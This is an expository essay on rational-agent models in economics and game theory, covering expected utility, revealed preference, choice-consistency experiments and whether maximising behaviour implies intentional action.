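# Rational agents as maximisers: goals and intentions in economics and game theory

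## Maximising, having a goal and acting intentionally

Economists and game theorists often explain the behaviour of people, organisations or animals by modelling them as rational agents. A rational agent chooses, from its available options, the one that scores highest on some numerical scale. Its objective function sets the scores by assigning a number to each possible outcome. In such models, a household maximises its satisfaction, a firm its profit, and a foraging bird perhaps the energy it takes in per hour.

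The theory began with people who gamble and trade, but it is now applied much more widely. Wikipedia's *Game theory* describes the field as an umbrella term for the study of decisions in humans, animals and computers. Researchers in AI alignment, who work on making AI systems do what people want, use much the same definition of a rational agent. Sotala, Alex_Altair and Bloom define one as anything that has a utility function, models its surroundings, works out what each available action would lead to and picks the one that gives it the most utility. They add that such agents are also called "goal-seeking".

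Going from "this behaviour maximises something" to "this agent seeks something" is a bigger step than it looks, because the first is a claim about numbers, while the second sounds like a claim about what the agent is trying to do.

### Options, outcomes and preferences

In *Decision Theory*, the philosopher Thoma considers a choice between a year on a boat in the Caribbean and a year at home. Going and staying are the options. How they turn out depends on whether the boat is seaworthy, which the decision-maker cannot control. Decision theorists call such possibilities states of the world. An option and a state together determine an outcome, such as a year afloat with storm damage. Thoma gives each outcome a utility, a number that is higher the more the agent prefers the outcome, and supposes an even chance that the boat is seaworthy.

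| | Boat seaworthy | Boat not seaworthy | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live on the boat | 200 | 20 | 110 |
| Stay at home | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The expected utility of an option is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If option A leads to outcome O₁ with probability p₁, O₂ with probability p₂ and so on, then EU(A) = p₁u(O₁) + p₂u(O₂) + … For the boat, this is 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 20 = 110, so an agent who maximises expected utility sails. Sailing has the higher expected utility as long as the probability p that the boat is sound exceeds 4/9, the value at which 20 + 180p equals 100.

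The modern theory derives utilities from an agent's preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) uses "prefer" to mean taking one option to be more desirable or choiceworthy than another. Many economists mean only that the agent chooses it, or would. In either sense, an agent's preferences put her options in order if they meet two conditions. She must be able to compare any two options, if only to be indifferent between them, and if she ranks Cardiff at least as high as Bangkok and Bangkok at least as high as Amsterdam, she must rank Cardiff at least as high as Amsterdam. For any finite list of options ordered this way, a theorist can write down a utility function that gives higher numbers to preferred options.

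Any numbers that put the outcomes in the agent's order of preference will do, so they can't be used to weigh risks. The Encyclopedia gives an example in which one option offers an even chance of outcomes numbered 2 and 4, and another offers an even chance of outcomes numbered 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first option looks better. Raising the 5 to 10 keeps the outcomes in the same order but changes the averages to 3 and 5, so the second option looks better.

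### Measuring utility with gambles

Frank Ramsey suggested a way around this in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed it in 1944. They made the options risky and asked how much risk a person will accept. Their options are lotteries, a technical term for anything whose possible outcomes have known probabilities.

Take someone, call her Ruth, who prefers £100 to £40 and £40 to nothing. Set u(£0) = 0 and u(£100) = 1. Now offer her either £40 for sure or a lottery that pays £100 with probability p and otherwise nothing, and vary p. At 30% she takes the £40, and at 90% she takes the lottery. Suppose that at 60% she doesn't care which she gets. Then the £40 must have the same utility as the lottery:

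u(£40) = 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6

The lottery pays £60 on average, so Ruth gives up £20 of expected money to avoid the gamble. Economists call her risk averse. In this framework, her caution appears as a bend in her utility function, with the first £40 accounting for 60% of the rise in utility from £0 to £100 and the next £60 for only 40%.

The 0.6 also implies predictions about what Ruth will choose. If she can choose between an even chance of £40 and a one-in-four chance of £100, she should take the first. The second lottery pays more on average, £25 compared with £20, but its expected utility is lower, 0.25 compared with 0.3. If she takes the second, either the 0.6 was wrong or she isn't maximising expected utility.

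The choice of 0 and 1 for the two ends was arbitrary. A theorist could multiply every utility by 4 and add 1, which gives £0 a utility of 1, £40 a utility of 3.4 and £100 a utility of 5. Ruth would still be indifferent between £40 and the 60% lottery, since 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4. Celsius and Fahrenheit differ in the same way, in where they put zero and in the size of a degree. No other changes to the scale are allowed. Squaring the original numbers, for example, keeps their order but gives £40 a utility of 0.36 and the lottery 0.6, which would imply that Ruth prefers the lottery. The step from £0 to £40 is one and a half times as big for her as the step from £40 to £100 on every permissible scale, so that comparison is meaningful. The claim that £100 is worth five thirds as much to her as £40 is meaningless, because that ratio depends on where the scale puts zero. Utilities also can't be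 compared between people, since someone else with exactly Ruth's utilities might care far more or far less about the outcomes.

All this took for granted that Ruth weighs lotteries by their expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern replaced the assumption with conditions on her preferences, now usually stated as four axioms:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, she prefers one or is indifferent.
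- Transitivity: if she ranks one lottery at least as high as a second, and the second at least as high as a third, she ranks the first at least as high as the third.
- Continuity: if one lottery lies between two others in her ranking, some gamble between the better and the worse is exactly as good to her as the one in the middle.
- Independence: if she ranks one lottery at least as high as another, she still does so after both become part of larger gambles that are otherwise identical.

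Continuity guarantees that Ruth has an indifference point, such as 60%. Some people object to it because it implies that they would accept some chance of death for £10. Stefánsson, in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk*, replies that the same people would presumably cross a road to pick up a £10 note. He also lists a fifth axiom, which others often leave implicit, that only the final probabilities matter to the agent, however many stages of gambling produce them.

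An example shows why the axioms lead to expected utility. Ruth has a lottery that pays £40 with probability 0.5, £100 with probability 0.25 and otherwise nothing. She is indifferent between £40 and a 60% chance of £100, so by independence the theorist can replace the £40 in the lottery with that chance. The lottery then gives her a 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.25 = 0.55 chance of £100, which is also its expected utility. Every lottery over these prizes can be reduced in this way to a single chance of £100, and Ruth prefers a bigger chance to a smaller one. By von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, an agent's preferences obey the axioms if and only if there is a utility function, unique except for its zero and unit, such that she always ranks lotteries by their expected utility.

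Theorists conclude only that they can *represent* such an agent as maximising expected utility. Stefánsson explains that this utility describes the agent's preferences numerically, without implying that it corresponds to anything she would recognise. Whether utilities are also states of mind is disputed.

The theorem does exclude some behaviour that many people find sensible. The French economist Maurice Allais published the best-known example in 1953. In Stefánsson's version, people first choose between £2,400 for sure and a lottery with a 33 in 34 chance of £2,500 and a 1 in 34 chance of nothing. Many choose the sure £2,400. Then they choose between a 34% chance of £2,400 and a 33% chance of £2,500, and many of the same people choose the £2,500 lottery. But the second pair of options is the first pair with a 66% chance of nothing mixed into both, so independence requires the same choice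 each time, and no utility function over sums of money fits the choices of people who switch.

### Other maximisers

In a game, each player's outcome depends on the other players' choices as well as her own. Two ice-cream sellers on a beach can each charge a high price or a low one. The table gives their daily profits in pounds, with seller A's first, and each seller's utility is her profit.

| | B charges high | B charges low |
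|---|---|---|
| A charges high | 100, 100 | 30, 130 |
| A charges low | 130, 30 | 60, 60 |

If B charges the high price, A earns £130 a day by undercutting and £100 by matching. If B charges the low price, A earns £60 by matching and £30 by staying high. The low price is better for A in both cases, and by symmetry for B. When both charge it, neither can gain by changing her price alone, so the pair of low prices is a Nash equilibrium, and the only one in this game. Each seller would earn £40 a day more if both charged the high price, but either could then gain another £30 by undercutting.

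In *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, Nash (1950) proved that every game with finitely many players and strategies has at least one such equilibrium if players may use mixed strategies, which means choosing among their actions with set probabilities. Rock-paper-scissors needs mixed strategies because any fixed pair of moves leaves at least one player wanting to switch, whereas neither wants to when both play each move a third of the time. Nash mapped each combination of strategies to all the combinations in which every player replies as well as possible to what the others did in the original one. This mapping meets the conditions of a theorem by Shizuo Kakutani, which guarantees that some combination is among its own best replies and is therefore an equilibrium. The proof doesn't show how players might find an equilibrium or whether they look for one.

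In the ice-cream game, neither seller wants both to charge the low price. Each wants the other to charge the high price. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* includes this possibility in its definition of the field, which studies outcomes that "might have been intended by none of the agents".

### What "does it maximise?" might mean

Suppose seller A charges the low price and it is indeed her most profitable choice. Someone who asks whether she maximises profit could be asking any of these:

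1. Do her choices fit the objective? That is, does she charge what a profit-maximiser would charge?
2. Is her behaviour directed at the objective? If circumstances changed, would her price change in whatever way kept profit high?
3. Does she act intentionally? Does she charge that price on purpose, for the sake of profit?

Maximising, having a goal and acting intentionally do not imply one another. Suppose A charges the low price because her father always did. Her choice fits the objective perfectly, but only by luck, since she would go on charging the same price and lose money if B left the beach. An observer has to change the circumstances and watch what she does to discover this, because prices from a summer in which nothing changed would look the same whether or not the fit was luck.

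The human body does adjust its behaviour, sweating in the heat and shivering in the cold to keep its temperature near 37°C. This is goal-directed in a modest sense, because the body reaches the same result despite a range of disturbances, but a person doesn't sweat on purpose.

People can also act intentionally without maximising. Those who make Allais's choices make each one deliberately and can explain why, often rather well. They don't want to risk ending up with nothing when they could have £2,400 for certain. Yet no utility function over money fits both choices.

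Even whether an agent's choices fit an objective depends on how the theorist describes the outcomes. Thoma discusses an agent who prefers b to a, c to b, and then a to c. These preferences form a cycle, so no assignment of numbers to the three outcomes can represent them. The cycle disappears if the theorist treats "a when the alternative is b" and "a when the alternative is c" as different outcomes. Some theorists similarly make the choices in Allais's problem fit an objective by counting "nothing, when I could have had £2,400" as worse than plain nothing. That may well be fair, since disappointment is real. But if there were no limit on such redescription, any behaviour would fit some objective, and finding a fit would reveal nothing about the agent. Thoma reports several proposed limits, including John Broome's, which allows a theorist to distinguish two outcomes only if it would not be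 irrational to prefer one to the other.

### Doing something on purpose

Philosophers use "intentional" and related words for different things. Intentionality is aboutness. Ruth's belief that the bus leaves at nine is about the bus, and her hope for sunshine is about the weather, and she can have both without doing anything. An intentional action is one done on purpose, such as running for the bus. An intention for the future, which Michael Bratman made the centre of a theory of planning, is a commitment to do something later. On Monday Ruth can intend to see the dentist on Friday, and she can have that intention all week without acting on it. She can also want sunshine on Friday, but she can't intend it, because she can't bring it about. To ask whether a maximiser acts intentionally is to ask whether it acts on purpose. A chess program's record of the position may well be about the board,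 but that alone doesn't show that the program moves its bishop on purpose.

In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe identified intentional actions as those to which the question "why?" applies, when it asks for the agent's reason for acting. Suppose Ruth opens the kitchen window to let the smoke out, and the draught slams a door upstairs. She opened the window intentionally, because she can give her reason for doing it. If someone asks why she slammed the door, she can say she had no idea she was doing it, so the question doesn't apply. Whether an action is intentional therefore depends on how it is described. The same movement of Ruth's arm was intentional as an opening of the window and unintentional as a slamming of the door. The question also doesn't apply when the answer gives only a cause, as when a man says he is sweating because the room is hot. It does apply when someone asked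 why they are doodling answers "no particular reason", and Anscombe counted such actions as intentional.

In 1963 Donald Davidson gave a fuller account of what goes on in the agent. Ruth wants the smoke gone and believes that opening the window will get rid of it. Her desire and belief rationalise the action by showing what she saw in it, and Davidson claimed that they also cause it. Suppose Ruth would also like to hear the band in the street, and knows that an open window would help. She now has two reasons for opening it, but she may have acted on only one. If she did it *because of* the smoke, something must make that true, and Davidson's answer is that her wish to be rid of the smoke moved her to act and her wish to hear the band did not. He challenged philosophers who denied that reasons are causes to explain that "because" some other way.

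A belief and a desire can cause the movement that fits them without making it intentional, as Davidson himself later pointed out. In his example, a climber wants to be rid of the weight of the man on his rope, and believes that loosening his grip would do it. The thought so unnerves him that his hand slips. His belief and desire caused him to loosen his grip, but he didn't drop the man on purpose. For that, they would have had to cause the movement in the right way, and Davidson despaired of spelling out what the right way is.

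Versions of his view nonetheless became what philosophers call the standard story of action. *The Priority of Intentional Action*, a recent paper against it, quotes Davidson's 1999 formula, "an intentional action is one explained by beliefs and desires that caused it", and notes that most of his present-day followers would replace the belief and desire with an intention. The paper argues that the idea of acting intentionally comes before the idea of an intention. On its reading of the evidence from developmental psychology, children grasp what it is to act intentionally before they grasp what it is to intend, so the first idea can't be built out of the second. This argument is about concepts and leaves open what has to happen inside an agent when it acts.

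Davidson's pair closely resembles the ingredients of expected utility, with probabilities in place of beliefs and utilities in place of desires. In 1954 Leonard Savage proved a theorem that recovers both probabilities and utilities from an agent's preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the standard reading of such results, which is that the probabilities represent what the agent believes and the utilities represent what she desires. Davidson himself later used decision theory to work out what people think and want from what they do.

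We cannot conclude that an agent acts intentionally just because her choices fit an expected-utility model. The model supplies beliefs and desires that rationalise her choices, but Davidson requires beliefs and desires that *cause* the action, and a representation theorem doesn't show that they do. Thoma makes the related point that the theorem shows only that we can represent the agent as maximising expected utility. We may also be able to represent her in other ways, and it takes a further argument to show that the numbers in this representation match what she actually believes and wants. Thoma also notes that someone can choose exactly as expected utility theory requires without having used the theory to decide.

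The gap seldom causes much trouble with people. Ruth's friends already assume that she has beliefs and desires, and they can ask her why she opened the window. But economists and biologists apply the same mathematics to firms and birds, and programmers apply it to software. A firm can explain what it did only through somebody who speaks for it, and a bird can't explain at all. A program that sets prices may contain little more than a table of prices and the profits that followed them. Any of the three might fit its objective more closely than Ruth fits hers, and it would still be an open question whether it acts intentionally.

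## Shoppers whose choices fit a utility function

Shoppers are a convenient first case because shops record what people buy and at what prices. Ruth's utilities came from her answers about gambles, but an economist can use receipts alone to check whether a shopper's purchases fit some utility function, without first guessing what she likes.

### What a receipt reveals

In 1938, Paul Samuelson set out the idea now called revealed preference. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, she has revealed that she prefers the first, or at least likes it as much. Utility was awkward for economists because they could observe only what people bought.

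A shopper buys only apples and pears. In the first week apples cost £2 a bag and pears £1, and she buys four bags of apples and one of pears. In the second week the prices are swapped, and she buys one bag of apples and four of pears.

| | Cost of 4 apples, 1 pear | Cost of 1 apple, 4 pears | She buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 (apples £2, pears £1) | £9 | £6 | 4 apples, 1 pear |
| Week 2 (apples £1, pears £2) | £6 | £9 | 1 apple, 4 pears |

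Each week she spends £9 when the other week's basket would have cost £6. Her first receipt reveals a preference for the apple basket over the pear basket, and her second reveals the opposite.

No utility function that gives higher numbers to more fruit can fit both receipts. In week 1 her £9 would also have bought one bag of apples and seven of pears. If she was maximising, the basket she chose scores at least as high as that one, and so higher than the pear basket, which has one bag of apples and only four of pears. In week 2 her £9 would also have bought seven bags of apples and one of pears, so by the same reasoning the pear basket scores higher than the apple basket, which contradicts the result from week 1.

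With more purchases, conflicts can run through a chain. If she bought A when she could have afforded B, and on another day bought B when she could have afforded C, then A counts as revealed preferred to C even if she never had to choose between them. The generalised axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, rules out both direct and chained conflicts. If A is revealed preferred to B, directly or through a chain, she must never buy B when A would have cost less. In symbols, where p·x is the cost of basket x at prices p, if xᵢ is revealed preferred to xⱼ, then pⱼ·xⱼ ≤ pⱼ·xᵢ. The axiom allows her to buy B when A costs the same, because she may be indifferent between them.

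All of this assumes that her tastes stay the same from one receipt to the next. Calnitsky and Dupuy-Spencer (2013), in *The economic consequences of homo economicus*, report an old objection that nobody buys the same basket twice at the same moment, and that tastes may change as time passes. The fruit buyer may have baked an apple pie in the first week and a pear tart in the second. Then she had a good reason for each purchase, and the two conflict only if we assume she wanted the same thing in both weeks.

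### Afriat's theorem

A utility function can fit a shopper's purchases only if they are consistent. In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved that consistency is also sufficient. If a finite set of purchases satisfies GARP, some utility function scores every basket the shopper bought at least as high as any other basket she could have afforded at the time.

A second shopper shows how to build one. She faces the same prices as the first, but buys two bags of apples and five of pears in week 1, when pears are cheap, and five of apples and two of pears in week 2. She spends £9 each week, and each basket would have cost £12 in the other week, so there is no conflict. Now score any basket by working out what it would cost at each week's prices and taking the lower figure. With x bags of apples and y of pears,

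u(x, y) = the smaller of 2x + y and x + 2y

Both of her baskets score 9. Any basket she could have afforded in week 1 costs at most £9 at that week's prices, so it can't score more than 9, and the same holds in week 2. So she behaves exactly like someone who maximises u. The theorem's functions are built the same way, from one expression for each purchase, with weights and constants chosen to fit.

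The function comes entirely from the receipts, and it isn't the only one that fits them. Adding 2 to the second expression gives another, in which u is the smaller of 2x + y and x + 2y + 2. Her week 1 basket still scores 9 and her week 2 basket now scores 11, each the highest score available to her that week. She is indifferent between the two baskets under the first function but prefers the one with more apples under the second. The receipts therefore don't settle whether she prefers one basket to the other.

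Afriat's theorem also guarantees that the function can be well-behaved, meaning that more is always better, small changes in the basket never make the score jump, and a blend of two baskets scores at least as high as the average of their scores. Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014) explain in an appendix to *Who Is (More) Rational?* that this guarantee follows from the straight budget lines. If some function that always favours more fits the shopper's choices, then a well-behaved one fits them too, so data of this kind can't be used to detect badly behaved tastes. The assumption that more is better is still needed, because without it an economist could fit any set of receipts by supposing that the shopper is indifferent between everything.

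Real people make slips, and GARP is all or nothing. Afriat therefore proposed an index, in 1972, of how badly a set of choices fails. It measures how far one would have to shrink all the shopper's budgets, for the purpose of comparing baskets, before the conflicts disappeared. Multiply each £9 by a number e between 0 and 1, and count a basket as a rejected alternative only if it cost no more than that. For the first shopper, e = 0.9 leaves £8.10, which still more than covers the other basket at £6. The conflict lasts until the reduced budget comes down to £6:

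e = 6/9 ≈ 0.67

At that point neither basket costs less than the budget for the week she chose the other, so her choices no longer break the rule. A shopper with no conflicts scores 1. One interpretation of 0.67 is that she wasted up to a third of her money, since each week she could have bought the basket she seemed to prefer in the other week and kept £3.

### Twenty-five choices for 1,182 people

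Choi and colleagues used the index on 1,182 adults recruited from a Dutch survey panel designed to represent the country's Dutch-speaking population. Each participant made 25 choices online, each time dividing points between a blue account and a red account. The computer then picked one of the two accounts with equal probability, and only the points in that account counted. Each point was worth €0.25, and participants received the winnings from one randomly selected choice.

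This is equivalent to a shopping problem. The points in the two accounts are the two goods, and the exchange rate between them, which changed from round to round, is their relative price. A cautious participant can buy equal amounts of both and know what she'll get, while a bolder one can gamble everything on the cheaper account.

The average score was 0.881, so budgets would have had to shrink by about 12% to remove a typical participant's conflicts. Choi and colleagues found that 269 people, or 22.8%, had no conflicts, and 45.2% scored above 0.95, a threshold Hal Varian had suggested for counting someone as close enough to a maximiser. They also measured the largest set of each person's choices that were consistent with one another. This set averaged about 22 of the 25 choices, so a few stray choices accounted for many of the failures.

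Whether 0.881 is high depends on how well someone would do with no preferences at all. In a simulation, 25,000 participants picked points on each budget line at random. Every one of them violated GARP, and their average score was 0.659. Only about 5% scored above 0.925, compared with more than half of the real participants. Chance is therefore a poor explanation of the real participants' consistency. But the simulation tests only one alternative to maximising, and people can do much better than a random chooser without maximising anything they care about.

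A participant who puts every point in the blue account, whatever the exchange rate, gets a perfect score because her choices maximise the function "points in the blue account". Yet each account is equally likely to pay out, so when blue is more expensive, switching to red would give her the same chance of a bigger prize, and it's hard to think of a good reason not to switch. Choi and colleagues found that 29 participants almost always chose the same end of the line. To catch such cases, they added a mirror image of each person's choices, with the two accounts swapped, and computed the index for the combined set. The average dropped from 0.881 to 0.733.

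They then tested whether consistency scores were related to household wealth, using the score of the person most involved in managing each household's money. Among the 517 households with the necessary data, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with about 18% more wealth, after controlling for income, education, occupation and family make-up. The estimate ranged from 15% to 19% across their specifications. Controlling for the household's income in earlier years hardly changed it, though one would expect a change if consistent people were richer only because they had earned more. The association was weaker with a stricter index of Varian's, and significant only at the 10% level.

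Choi and colleagues conclude that the score reflects an ability to make good decisions in many areas of life. They also deliberately take the stronger view that choices which maximise no utility function "cannot be considered purposeful". That seems too strong. Like the people who make Allais's choices, the woman who baked a pie one week and a tart the next acted purposefully both times, even though her receipts conflict. Elsewhere they acknowledge that choices can violate GARP because of an unobserved factor, such as a shifting point of comparison. The score can measure whether all of a person's choices fit one fixed ranking.

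### The same people in the supermarket

If the score measured a general ability, people who did well in the experiment should also be consistent when buying food. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (2025) tested this with 1,055 regular customers of a Chinese supermarket chain. The customers divided tokens between two accounts in 22 rounds, much as the Dutch participants had. The paper also used two years of the customers' purchase records, treating each month's spending on meat and vegetables as one choice.

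The average consistency scores were almost identical, 0.941 in the experiment and 0.946 in the supermarket, but a customer's consistency with tokens did not predict her consistency with meat and vegetables. Within the supermarket, consistency in one pair of food categories had little or no relation to consistency in another. In a second experiment, with 302 other customers, the correlations between tasks were somewhat higher, between about 0.25 and 0.41.

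The supermarket's 0.946 is high compared with the score of a uniformly random chooser, who would seldom reach 0.9 with these budgets. The researchers therefore tried a harder comparison. They kept each customer's monthly prices and budgets but shuffled the shares of spending that went to meat and to vegetables among the months. This preserved the customer's habits but removed any connection between a month's prices and how she split her spending that month. They classed a customer as an approximate maximiser if fewer than 5% of the shuffled versions scored higher than her real choices.

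On this test, 77% of the customers were approximate maximisers in the experiment, but only 23% were in the supermarket. Those who passed in the experiment were no more likely than the others to pass in the supermarket. A customer can have a high score and still fail the test if, for example, she spends about 60% of her money on meat every month. Her choices will be nearly consistent however the months are shuffled, so her score depends little on how she responds to the prices in any particular month.

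This doesn't prove that the other 77% shop at random. The supermarket test is rougher because the researchers didn't know each customer's monthly budget for meat and vegetables and had to construct it from what she spent. Customers' preferences in spring also differed from those in autumn and winter, and purchases at a discount fitted a different pattern from those at full price. Such changes in taste aren't a sign of confusion. Even so, the results fit poorly with the idea of a single ability that people carry from one kind of choice to the next. The Dutch link with wealth could still be genuine if, say, people who cope well with an unfamiliar money problem on a screen also cope well with pensions and mortgages, but that skill need not extend to buying groceries.

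### Becker's random shoppers

Long before these experiments, economists had more familiar evidence for maximising in the law of demand. When the price of something goes up, people buy less of it. Utility theory predicts this for most goods, and market data generally support this prediction. But in 1962 Gary Becker showed that shoppers with no preferences would produce the same pattern.

Suppose each shopper has £20 for fruit, spends all of it, and lands on her basket by chance, with every point on the budget line equally likely. Apples and pears both cost £1 a bag. She may end up with anything from no apples to 20 bags, so on average she buys 10. If the price of apples doubles, £20 buys at most 10 bags, and the average falls to 5. In general, a shopper with m pounds facing price p can buy any amount from 0 to m/p, and the average is halfway along:

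average amount bought = m / (2p)

The average falls whenever p rises. One shopper might well buy more apples after the increase, since she chooses at random, but in a large crowd these random differences average out. The result also doesn't depend on every point being equally likely. If random shoppers spent an average of 30% of their money on apples whatever the price, the crowd's average would be 0.3m/p, which also falls as p rises.

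Part of this drop occurs because more expensive apples make everyone poorer. Economists usually remove that effect by imagining that shoppers receive enough extra money to afford the old average basket, here 10 bags of each fruit, which now costs £30. With £30 and apples at £2 a bag, random shoppers buy an average of 7.5 bags of apples, still fewer than 10, and 15 bags of pears. Becker also considered inert shoppers, who keep buying whatever they bought before for as long as they can. Some can still do so, but anyone who used to buy 18 bags of apples must cut back, because £30 now buys at most 15. Calnitsky and Dupuy-Spencer attribute the fall in the average here too to the limit set by the budget.

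The random crowd resembles maximisers even more closely than this suggests. Suppose every shopper maximises x × y, the number of bags of apples times the number of bags of pears. Each would spend half of their money on each fruit and so buy exactly m/(2p) bags of apples, which is also the average in Becker's random crowd. A researcher who had only the crowd's average purchases would find that they satisfy GARP perfectly and could write down the utility function, even though no shopper was maximising it. Individual receipts would reveal the mistake, because random choosers constantly make choices that conflict with each other, as the simulations for the Dutch experiment show. Becker's argument therefore weakens inferences from market totals much more than it weakens tests on one person's choices.

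Becker wanted to defend economists' conclusions about markets from critics who pointed out that people are often irrational. He wasn't trying to get rid of utility theory, but in a passage that the website Fresh Economic Thinking reproduces, he conceded that the main evidence for treating households "as if" they were rational equally supports treating them "as if" they were irrational.

An "as if" model predicts behaviour by supposing a calculation that the agent need not perform. Milton Friedman defended such models in 1953, arguing that economists should judge them by their predictions, however unrealistic their assumptions. Calnitsky and Dupuy-Spencer argue that if a model of random shoppers predicts just as well that demand falls as prices rise, and assumes less about shoppers, then Friedman's standard gives no reason to insist on maximisers. They add that economists who switched to random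 shoppers would lose the usual argument that free trade benefits both sides, because it relies on people accepting only the deals they prefer, and random shoppers don't do that.

Kirzner (1962), in *Rational Action and Economic Theory*, accepted that random shoppers would respond to price changes as Becker said, but objected that Becker had not explained where the prices come from. Suppose apples are priced too low and the shop sells out by noon. The price will rise towards the level where supply matches demand only if a disappointed customer offers more the next day, or the shopkeeper notices the empty shelf and charges more. Either way, someone must have had a plan, seen it fail and made a better one. According to Econlib's summary, Kirzner argued that not everyone in a market can take prices as given, and at least some people must act purposefully. He thought it perverse to set purposes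 aside. In a remark quoted in Liberty Matters (2018), an online forum on economics and politics, he said that if molecules had purposes, physicists would certainly want to use that information.

Calnitsky and Dupuy-Spencer reply that purposes may not be needed to explain prices either, and point to simulated auctions in which programs bidding at random within a budget brought prices close to equilibrium. Even if Kirzner is right about prices, his objection only gives a reason to think that purposeful people are at work somewhere in a market. Becker's point about shoppers still holds, so a falling demand curve isn't evidence that the customers are maximising.

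Becker's random shopper later became the standard alternative to utility maximisation in experiments, including the Dutch one. Moscati and Tubaro (2009), in *Random behavior and the as-if defense of rational choice theory*, examine experiments that compare utility maximisation with random choice as explanations of what people buy. A later version of their paper, *Becker random behavior and the as-if defense of rational choice theory*, covers six such experiments. It concludes that the as-if defence is "weak" in several senses and has been bad for the design of experiments. The defence could have this effect because an economist who cares only whether people choose *as if* they maximised has little incentive to find out how they do choose, and may be satisfied once maximisation fits the data better than random choice does.

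### Rules that pass the test

The more serious alternatives to maximising are simple rules, some of which satisfy GARP. Choi and colleagues note that a person who adopts a rule to cope with a complicated choice may be perfectly consistent as a result, but her choices may then not reveal her true preferences. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* cites later experimental work by Geoffroy de Clippel and colleagues, which found that many of the subjects whose choices fitted a utility function were following rules of thumb that mimicked one.

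The supermarket researchers found signs of the same thing in their second experiment. In one task, the 302 customers divided tokens between two accounts, only one of which would pay out. In another, they divided tokens between themselves and a stranger. When the two prices were similar, about 26% stayed near the middle of the line in each task. A utility function can account for this habit as caution in the first task and fairness in the second. Caution and fairness have no obvious connection, yet 45% of those who stayed near the middle in the first task also did so in the second, compared with 20% of everyone else. The researchers think it more likely that people used the same rule in both because the tasks looked alike on the screen. If so, the utility functions that fit these choices misdescribe why people made them.

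Suppose two neighbours each spend half of their fruit money on apples and half on pears every week. One likes a balance of the two in her fruit salad and has found that this split gives her the best salad for the money. The other splits her money this way only because her mother did. Their receipts are the same, and the utility function x × y, where x and y are the amounts of apples and pears, fits both. But the function leaves out the salad, which is the reason the first neighbour would give for buying pears. Behaviourists about preference don't regard this as a defect, since they take a utility function to be only a summary of choices, while mentalists think it should describe a state of mind that helps to cause those choices.

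## A coffee buyer: utility as state of mind or summary of choices

Franz is at work and wants a coffee. He thinks there is none in the office but some at Starbucks, so he goes to Starbucks and buys a cappuccino. Dietrich and List (2016) use this example in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* to ask what economists are describing when they write down somebody's utilities.

An economist might model the errand by assigning Franz a utility of 10 for coffee, 6 for staying at his desk without one, and 0 for walking to Starbucks and finding it shut. Franz thinks the probability that it is open is 0.9. Going therefore has an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9, which is more than the 6 he gets by staying.

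Mentalists take the 10, 6 and 0 to measure how much Franz wants each outcome, and the 0.9 to measure how sure he is. They think these desires and this confidence caused him to go out. Behaviourists take the same numbers as shorthand for what he does and would do: he goes when the chance is 90%, and would stay at his desk if it fell below 60%. For a behaviourist, "he went because going had the higher utility" only repeats that he chooses to go, so it doesn't give a cause.

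The dispute bears on whether Franz acts intentionally. Davidson held that an action is intentional only if a belief and a desire caused it. If mentalists are right, an economist who finds the correct model of Franz has found the belief and desire that caused his action. If behaviourists are right, Franz may still have acted intentionally, but we couldn't learn this from the model alone.

### Economics without minds

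The best-known recent behaviourists in economics are Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer of Princeton, who began circulating a paper called "The case for mindless economics" in 2005 and published it in 2008. They were answering behavioural economists, who, despite the name, want more psychology in economic models. Moscati (2021), in *On the recent philosophy of decision theory*, credits their paper with setting off a long argument about what preferences are. Dietrich and List find three claims in it:

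- Economists should test their theories only against evidence of what people choose.
- A theory means no more than what it implies about choices, so two theories that imply the same choices are the same theory.
- A theory should represent people's choices, ideally as the maximisation of an objective function.

On this view, if Franz says he was desperate for caffeine, that is not evidence for or against an economic theory. One economist may think he went for the coffee and another that he went to get away from his desk, but if they agree about what he would choose in every situation, they don't disagree as economists. Moscati quotes Gul and Pesendorfer, who define preferring one option to another as being ready to choose it when both are available.

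Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, defends a milder behaviourism and explains its appeal. People choose out of habit, impulse, duty and calculation, and psychologists disagree about how they do it. Decision theory also fits some of the behaviour of rats and pigeons, whose psychology presumably differs from ours. An economist who defines preference by choice can use one theory for all of them without first settling how they make their choices.

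Ross, in *The Economic Agent*, questions whether the agent in an economic model is a person. He defines an agent as "a reference point for ascription of a utility function", which could be a household, a firm, the population of a country or a group of neurons, depending on the model. In 1871, William Stanley Jevons wrote about agents who had human sensations, though even he meant only the side of a person concerned with material wants. Later economists, above all Samuelson, removed the sensations, and the modern definition doesn't mention a body or a mind. Suppose Franz gives up caffeine. His utility function changes, so by Ross's definition the economist now has a different agent, although Franz is still the same man. Ross considers this an excellent reason not to equate agents with people.

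If Ross is right, the differences between real people and the agents in economic models are no objection to economics. He thinks economists mainly study markets, where the quirks of individuals matter little. Moscati finds this inaccurate, since a large share of economists have spent the last forty years or so building models of individual decisions. Someone can also agree that some agents are countries and still ask whether the utilities are in the agent's head when the agent is Franz. Francesco Guala's view, as Moscati reports it, allows for both kinds of agent. Guala takes a preference to be a disposition to choose one thing over another in certain circumstances, given certain beliefs. Something other than psychology produces this disposition in a committee or a jellyfish, but in a human being it is mainly psychology, so the mentalist may speak of states of mind in the human case.

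Defining preference by choice alone is difficult because choices also depend on beliefs. Suppose Franz hears a false rumour that Starbucks has closed down, and stays at his desk. To an observer he has the same options as yesterday, yet he has chosen differently. Thoma accepts that economists must therefore describe the options as the chooser sees them, which requires them to refer to his beliefs but not his desires.

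Game theorists also need players to have preferences about things they can't choose. Each ice-cream seller on the beach wants the other to charge the high price, but neither can set the other's price. A behaviourist can talk about what seller A would pick if she controlled both prices, though nobody will ever observe that choice. This is a problem if choices are the only evidence. Moscati notes that critics found the same problem in Gul and Pesendorfer's own model of temptation, which includes preferences between situations that the decision-maker can't choose.

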